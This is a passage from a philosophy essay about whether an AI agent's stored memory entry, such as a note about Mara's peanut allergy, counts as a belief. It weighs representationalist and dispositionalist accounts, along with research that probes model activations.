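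Fodor and others also use the picture of a "belief box". People believe that Mara cannot eat peanuts if a representation with that content is in their belief box, and want it to be true if the same representation is in their desire box. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism, think this picture has misled people. In their view, its point was that believing, doubting and hoping can have the same content because they involve the same representation in different roles. It implied nothing about where or how a mind stores its beliefs.

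Mara's agent has a directory of files that looks a lot like a belief box, but being in the directory isn't enough to make a sentence a belief, as Chalmers's point about attitudes showed.

### Three demands on a vehicle

Representationalists can set stronger or weaker requirements for a belief's vehicle. The weakest is that a vehicle exists, meaning a distinct item that carries the belief's content. The peanut entry plainly meets this requirement, whether or not a search ever returns it.

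A representationalist may also require the representation to be inside the believer. A stored entry meets this requirement if the believer is the whole scaffolded agent, but not if it is the language model alone.

Most representationalists also require the representation to be ready for use in reasoning when it is relevant. The table shows whether several items meet these requirements if we treat the whole agent as the believer.

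| Item | Exists | Inside the agent | Poised to affect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut entry, scattered misses | Yes | Yes | On four errands in five |
| Peanut entry, patterned misses | Yes | Yes | Except in bookings |
| Entry that no search returns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Backup that only developers can reach | Yes | No | No |
| Web page about the Lisbon bridge | Yes | No | If the agent searches the web |

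Someone who makes only the first two demands will say that Mara's agent believes the entry during all 100 errands, in both versions of the case. They attribute belief more readily than Schwitzgebel, for whom the patterned agent is at best in between believing and not believing. But they also have to say that the agent believes the entry that no search returns.

Adding the third demand avoids that result, but "poised" can mean several things. If the entry needs only one working route to the agent's reasoning, it is poised in both versions, because a direct question always brings it up. If it must be available on most of the occasions when it is relevant, it is again poised in both, because it is available on 80% of them. If it must be available for every ordinary kind of task, it is not poised in the patterned version. A dispositionalist faces the same choices in deciding how closely the agent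 must match the stereotype.

### Sentences in a memory stream

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that a sentence in an agent's memory is the best candidate for a belief, and they rely mainly on the 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues. As they describe it, each character in the simulated town records its observations as ordinary sentences in a "memory stream". The language model draws general conclusions from a selection of these memories and writes a plan for the day. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

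Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI agents that store sentences in memory meet all of Fodor's conditions for belief. The sentences can be true or false, their presence in memory helps to cause what the agent does, and an observer can reason about the agent's behaviour from what it believes and wants. Fodor thought that people think in an inner code, the language of thought, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that for these agents "their language of thought is English".

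However, they make the claim about the best candidate while discussing dispositionalism, on the grounds that the right dispositions accompany the sentence. In their discussion of Fodor, the sentence qualifies because of its own content and causal role. The two arguments agree about sentences the agent regularly uses but differ about an entry it never retrieves. Such an entry brings no dispositions, so the dispositional argument gives no reason to call it a belief.

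Fodor's conditions don't clearly settle the matter either. An entry the agent never retrieves can still be true. It may also have causal powers it never exercises, as an unstruck match has the power to light a fire, but in that sense almost any legible sentence has the power to influence the agent. The generalizations of everyday psychology need only be "largely true" of the states in question. An agent could satisfy that condition because most of its stored sentences guide its actions, even if some never do. The conditions specify when a system has beliefs at all, but leave open whether each sentence in its files is a belief.

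The party example doesn't help decide this, because the software passed the character's goal to the part of the program that wrote its plans, so no search had to find it. A better test would compare two agents that act as though they had never heard of Mara's allergy. One of them has a stored sentence about it that no search returns. If having the sentence is enough for belief, only that agent believes she cannot eat peanuts, although no question or errand could reveal the difference. It is more plausible that both agents are ignorant of the allergy and that one stores a sentence it cannot use.

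### Looking for beliefs in activations

Other philosophers look for representations inside the language model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein propose that a model's activations represent the world. Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes as it processes a text, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using a second program called a probe, they could determine from the model's activations alone whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

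A state can carry information about an Othello board without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what a probe reads from the model be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that accuracy is not enough. They tested a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell that had done well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that it had not been detecting truth in general.

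Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the denial of either as false. But properties other than truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, can be just as coherent.

Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way for different subjects, so that a probe developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that models don't do this, because the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

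Use requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it had used the representation.

Later work has strengthened parts of the case. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear structure for truth and falsehood in sufficiently large models, and could change how a model treated a statement by altering its activations. Bürger and colleagues found two directions in the activations that track truth, a general one and one that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. The evidence on whether models use these representations is less clear, and Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers do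 not agree on whether these models have beliefs.

Whether Mara's agent meets the four requirements depends on what is in its context window. When the window contains the entry, a probe might find that the model marks "Mara cannot eat peanuts" as true and "Mara can eat peanuts" as false. Researchers could then reverse this marking and see whether the agent orders satay. When the entry is missing, nothing in the model carries the information, because its parameters contain nothing about Mara. Uniformity concerns only how a model marks the sentences it processes, so a model that represents truth uniformly could still disregard the allergy in every booking if the entry never reached it.

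If beliefs are activations, an unretrieved entry is never a belief. The agent would believe that Mara cannot eat peanuts only while the entry was in its context window. This resembles Palermos's view that people believe only what they are thinking at the moment, and it attributes far fewer beliefs to Mara's agent than Dennett or Schwitzgebel would.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a model believes at a given time. They note that standard models keep nothing from one session to the next, and suggest that stability over time may matter more for systems with lasting memory. A representationalist could therefore treat the stored entry as the vehicle of the standing belief and the model's activations as the vehicle of the occurrent one. She would still have to say how reliably the entry must produce those activations.

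Their main reason for looking inside the model is also weaker for a scaffolded agent. They think a language model's behavior is poor evidence of what it believes, because the model only produces text, makes no long-term plans and may have no preferences. But Mara's agent buys food and books tables, often enough for an observer to find patterns in its choices.

Friedman and Duede criticize the strategy of finding an internal state and checking it against a list of the features of belief. They worry that a probe may detect acceptance rather than belief, and they point out that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In the Othello research, classifying squares as "mine" and "yours" gave very different results from classifying them as black and white. Similarly, a probe for truth may be detecting what experts widely believe. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience: nobody would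 discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Friedman and Duede would begin by observing what a system does while varying its training, instructions, prompts, tools and context window.

Mara's agent is a good example for Friedman and Duede. A probe would find the allergy represented during a grocery order but not during a booking. Neither result would reveal that the agent fails on every booking, which an observer could find out by giving it different errands. But their argument is mainly about how to discover beliefs, so a representationalist can agree that researchers should begin with behaviour and still hold that they are looking for an internal state.

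### The psychological evidence against dispositionalism

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue for internal representations partly from how beliefs cause behaviour. They say a disposition causes nothing without an event, such as the activation of a representation, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that if this is a brain state, no one has found brain areas that correspond to particular beliefs, and if it is a mental representation, the dispositionalist has conceded the point.

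They also rely on several findings from psychology:

- People sort a pack of cards faster, and with fewer mistakes, when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The instructions select the same cards, so the difference seems to come from how people represent the task.
- In a 1959 experiment, people did a boring task and then took either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. Those who received $1 later said that they had liked the task more. The usual explanation is that they had no good excuse for lying, so they came to believe that they hadn't lied.
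- People who have read the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" respond faster to an 8 after a 3 has appeared too briefly for them to notice. An 8 doesn't speed up their response to a 3. They seem to make the inference automatically, from the form of the sentence.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, stored representations with an internal structure explain all these results, whereas a list of dispositions merely records them.

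The case of Mara's agent closely parallels the card experiment. Suppose its note read "Groundnuts are off the menu for M." This means the same as the actual entry, but a search might return it on different errands. The wording would then explain some of the agent's dispositions, and an engineer could change those dispositions by rewording the note.

The other findings are harder to apply to agents. People's beliefs shift to protect their opinion of themselves, and a claim that someone rejected because of its source can become more convincing as she forgets the source. A text file doesn't change in either way, which is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to attribute beliefs to agents. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that psychological laws like these define the causal role of belief. If they are right, the peanut entry may not be a belief, even though the agent stores it more literally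 than a brain stores anything. If everyday psychology defines the role, as Fodor's conditions suggest, the entry has a better chance, but the experiments are then evidence about human belief more than about belief in general.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that personality traits, to which Schwitzgebel compares beliefs, can help to explain behaviour. For example, knowing that someone is conscientious lets us predict that she won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they object that conscientiousness isn't an inner cause of her washing up. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because he leaves inner causes to the sciences that study each kind of mind. "It believes Mara cannot eat peanuts" would then explain an agent's choice of a safe lunch by relating it to the agent's other choices. The stored entry, the retriever and the model would explain how the agent made that choice.

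Schwitzgebel also argues, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how minds work and mistake a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. One difficulty he raises, the Problem of Causal Specification, is how to say which particular representations play the relevant causal role. If a man fetches a beer, for example, did he act on a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is a cold drink in the kitchen, or both?

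An engineer can partly answer such questions about Mara's agent. She can remove the peanut entry, run the errand many times and see how much more often the agent chooses satay. But if the search returned two copies of the entry, removing either one might change nothing, even though the two together affected the choice. She would also find it much harder to remove the fact that satay contains peanuts, because it has no separate place in the model's parameters. The problem is therefore easier to solve for the store than for a brain, but it remains for everything that the model contributes.

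### Stored beliefs with uneven access

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that in-between cases count against representationalism. They distinguish failures of storage from failures of access. A representation can vary in how many of the mind's systems can access it, how easily each can do so, how many conditions it comes up under, and how much it affects behaviour. On their reading, someone who can recognize Konstantin's surname but not recall it may still have it stored, and Ben has stored the belief that the bridge is closed but fails to access it as he sets off.

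This way of talking fits Mara's agent well, because in both versions of the case the entry is in the store and the agent fails only to access it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a person literally believes what she has stored. They would presumably say that Mara's agent believes the entry on every errand, if an agent's entries can be beliefs at all. They accept that their theory will often conflict with our ordinary judgments about what people believe, and they trust the science more.

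They also think a mind keeps its beliefs in separate stores, which may disagree. They object that Egan, Elga and Rayo's account of fragmentation only restates what people do, because it doesn't say what is fragmented. A real division between stores would explain the pattern in the agent's misses. For example, the agent's booking software might search its own folder of restaurant notes and never open the folder about Mara. But an agent that searches a single store for the wrong things would have no such division.

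Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also explain in-between cases by internal processes, but they separate cases that Schwitzgebel treats alike. They treat Konstantin's name as a problem of access. Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, feels sure in church that there is a higher power but argues otherwise in debates. Moore and Botterill think he has two conflicting beliefs, and that circumstances decide which of them guides him. Ben may also have conflicting beliefs, or merely a habit that takes over when he is tired.

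The same distinction could help Mara. Suppose the agent books a satay restaurant because it retrieved an old note that she loves satay. From the outside, this looks like a missed search, but better retrieval might not fix the problem, because an agent that retrieved both notes would still have to choose between them.

Moore and Botterill don't conclude that every stored representation is a belief in the full sense. A representation might be used every day or once in a lifetime, and it might affect all of someone's thinking or only one part of it. They see no need for a rule about where on these scales a person "really believes" something. On their view, an engineer who finds the peanut entry has not yet answered Mara's question about what her agent believes, and in the patterned version there may be no clear answer. Schwitzgebel reaches a very similar verdict, but he thinks the case is unclear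 because the agent matches only part of a pattern, whereas Moore and Botterill think it is unclear because the agent has a definite piece of information with limited influence.

### Whether beliefs have stereotypes

Moore and Botterill's main objection to Schwitzgebel is that a belief doesn't dispose anyone to do anything in particular, because its effects depend on everything else the person thinks and wants. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink it, but Socrates believed it and drank. Someone who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. For many other beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, they find little to put in a stereotype beyond a readiness to say so when one wants to be informative. They conclude that beliefs are information, and that people's attitudes and circumstances determine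 what they do with it.

The peanut entry fits this description well. If an agent wanted to harm Mara, the same entry would lead it to order satay. Schwitzgebel can reply that such an agent still has many of a believer's dispositions, since it would conclude that satay is dangerous for her and be surprised to learn that she had eaten some safely. Its malice would excuse this departure from the stereotype of a believer, much as Joe's stinginess excuses his failure to offer his guests a beer. Moore and Botterill think such exceptions are too common for the idea of a stereotype to survive.

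Whoever is right, the objection doesn't explain the 20 misses. Mara's agent wants the same things on all its errands, and on those 20 the information has no effect. Moore and Botterill also allow that people have countless stored beliefs which they will probably never act on. But someone may never act on a belief because no occasion arises, and she could still draw on it if one did. If no search returns an entry, the agent would not use it even if the occasion arose every day.

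### Obvious beliefs that nobody has stored

Lycan's claim about his wife's height raised the question of whether people believe obvious things they have never considered. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, opposes the belief box picture. In the published version, he considers someone who believes that there are eight planets. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, but does she believe that there are fewer than ten, or fewer than 127? The list is endless, and she seems unlikely to have a separate representation for each item.

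Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that these are questions for experiment. A person has stored some representations and can infer others from them, and inference generally takes longer than recall. If she agrees more quickly that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127, she has probably stored the first claim and inferred the second. They admit that timing alone isn't decisive, because recalling a password she hasn't used in a while may take longer than an easy inference.

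We can check which sentences Mara's agent has stored without timing its responses. The store contains "Mara cannot eat peanuts" but not "Mara cannot eat peanut brittle" or "Mara cannot eat peanuts on Thursdays". If only stored sentences can be beliefs, the agent doesn't believe that peanut brittle is unsafe for her, although it would readily say that it is.

A representationalist can avoid this result by allowing tacit beliefs, which have no internal representation of their own but follow easily from beliefs that do. She then has to say how easy the inference must be. The inference about peanut brittle is trivial, the one about satay needs a fact from the model's parameters, and one about a restaurant that fries everything in groundnut oil needs several facts. The agent also has to retrieve the entry before it can infer anything from it, so in the patterned version neither the stored belief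 nor these tacit beliefs would play any part in bookings.

Tacit belief makes representationalism less distinct from dispositionalism. If the agent tacitly believes that peanut brittle is unsafe for Mara because it is ready to draw that conclusion, then a disposition determines whether it has the belief. People have far more obvious beliefs than they could store as sentences, so most beliefs would be tacit in this way. Representationalists can still say that stored beliefs explain these dispositions, but not that every belief requires a representation with the same content.

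### Two agents that behave alike

Dennett's view implies that an agent trained to know about the peanuts would have the same belief as one that stored a note about them. Representationalists have more trouble with such a pair, since the two agents could give the same answers and make the same choices on every errand even though only the note-keeping agent has the peanut entry in its store.

| What belief is | Note-keeping agent | Trained agent |
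|---|---|---|
| A part of the best interpretation (Dennett) | Believes | Believes |
| A match with a stereotype (Schwitzgebel, for belief*) | Depends on the pattern of misses | The same |
| A stored sentence | Believes | Doesn't believe |
| Information in the model's parameters | Doesn't believe | Believes |
| An activation that represents the fact | Believes only while reading the entry | Believes only while such an activation occurs |
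| Stored information in any format | Believes | Believes |

Two forms of representationalism imply opposite answers about which of the two agents has the belief. On one, beliefs are stored sentences, so only the note-keeping agent has it. On the other, the believer is the language model and its standing beliefs are whatever its parameters encode, so only the trained agent has it. Neither answer is attractive to Mara, who sees the same lunches arrive from both agents.

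A more liberal representationalist can avoid both. Moore and Botterill argue that beliefs come in many formats, including mental maps, images, and memories of smells and tastes, and that this is how animals and small children can have beliefs. Parameters could be one more format. Both agents would then believe that Mara cannot eat peanuts, which is probably what most people would say.

But it becomes harder to say what requiring a vehicle adds. An engineer can find the peanut entry without watching the agent act. She would have great difficulty finding which of the trained agent's parameters hold the same information, and her main evidence that they hold it would be that the agent acts on it. A probe might help, but she would have to check it against the agent's answers and choices. In practice, she would attribute the belief to the trained agent on much the same grounds as a dispositionalist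 would.

It would also be hard to keep the two agents alike. If Mara reported that her doctor had been mistaken, the note-keeping agent could correct one line of text. The trained agent would have to save a new note contradicting its parameters, and then find that note whenever food came up. The agents therefore have different dispositions to change their minds, and Schwitzgebel can count this as a difference in how well they match the stereotype. The test is cleanest when it covers only the period before the agents receive new information.

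The vehicles matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose both agents book a table at the satay restaurant. The note-keeping agent's developers could check its retrieval log to see whether the allergy entry reached the model. The trained agent has no such log, so its developers would have to look at the model's activations to find out whether it failed to represent the allergy while booking, or represented it and chose satay anyway.
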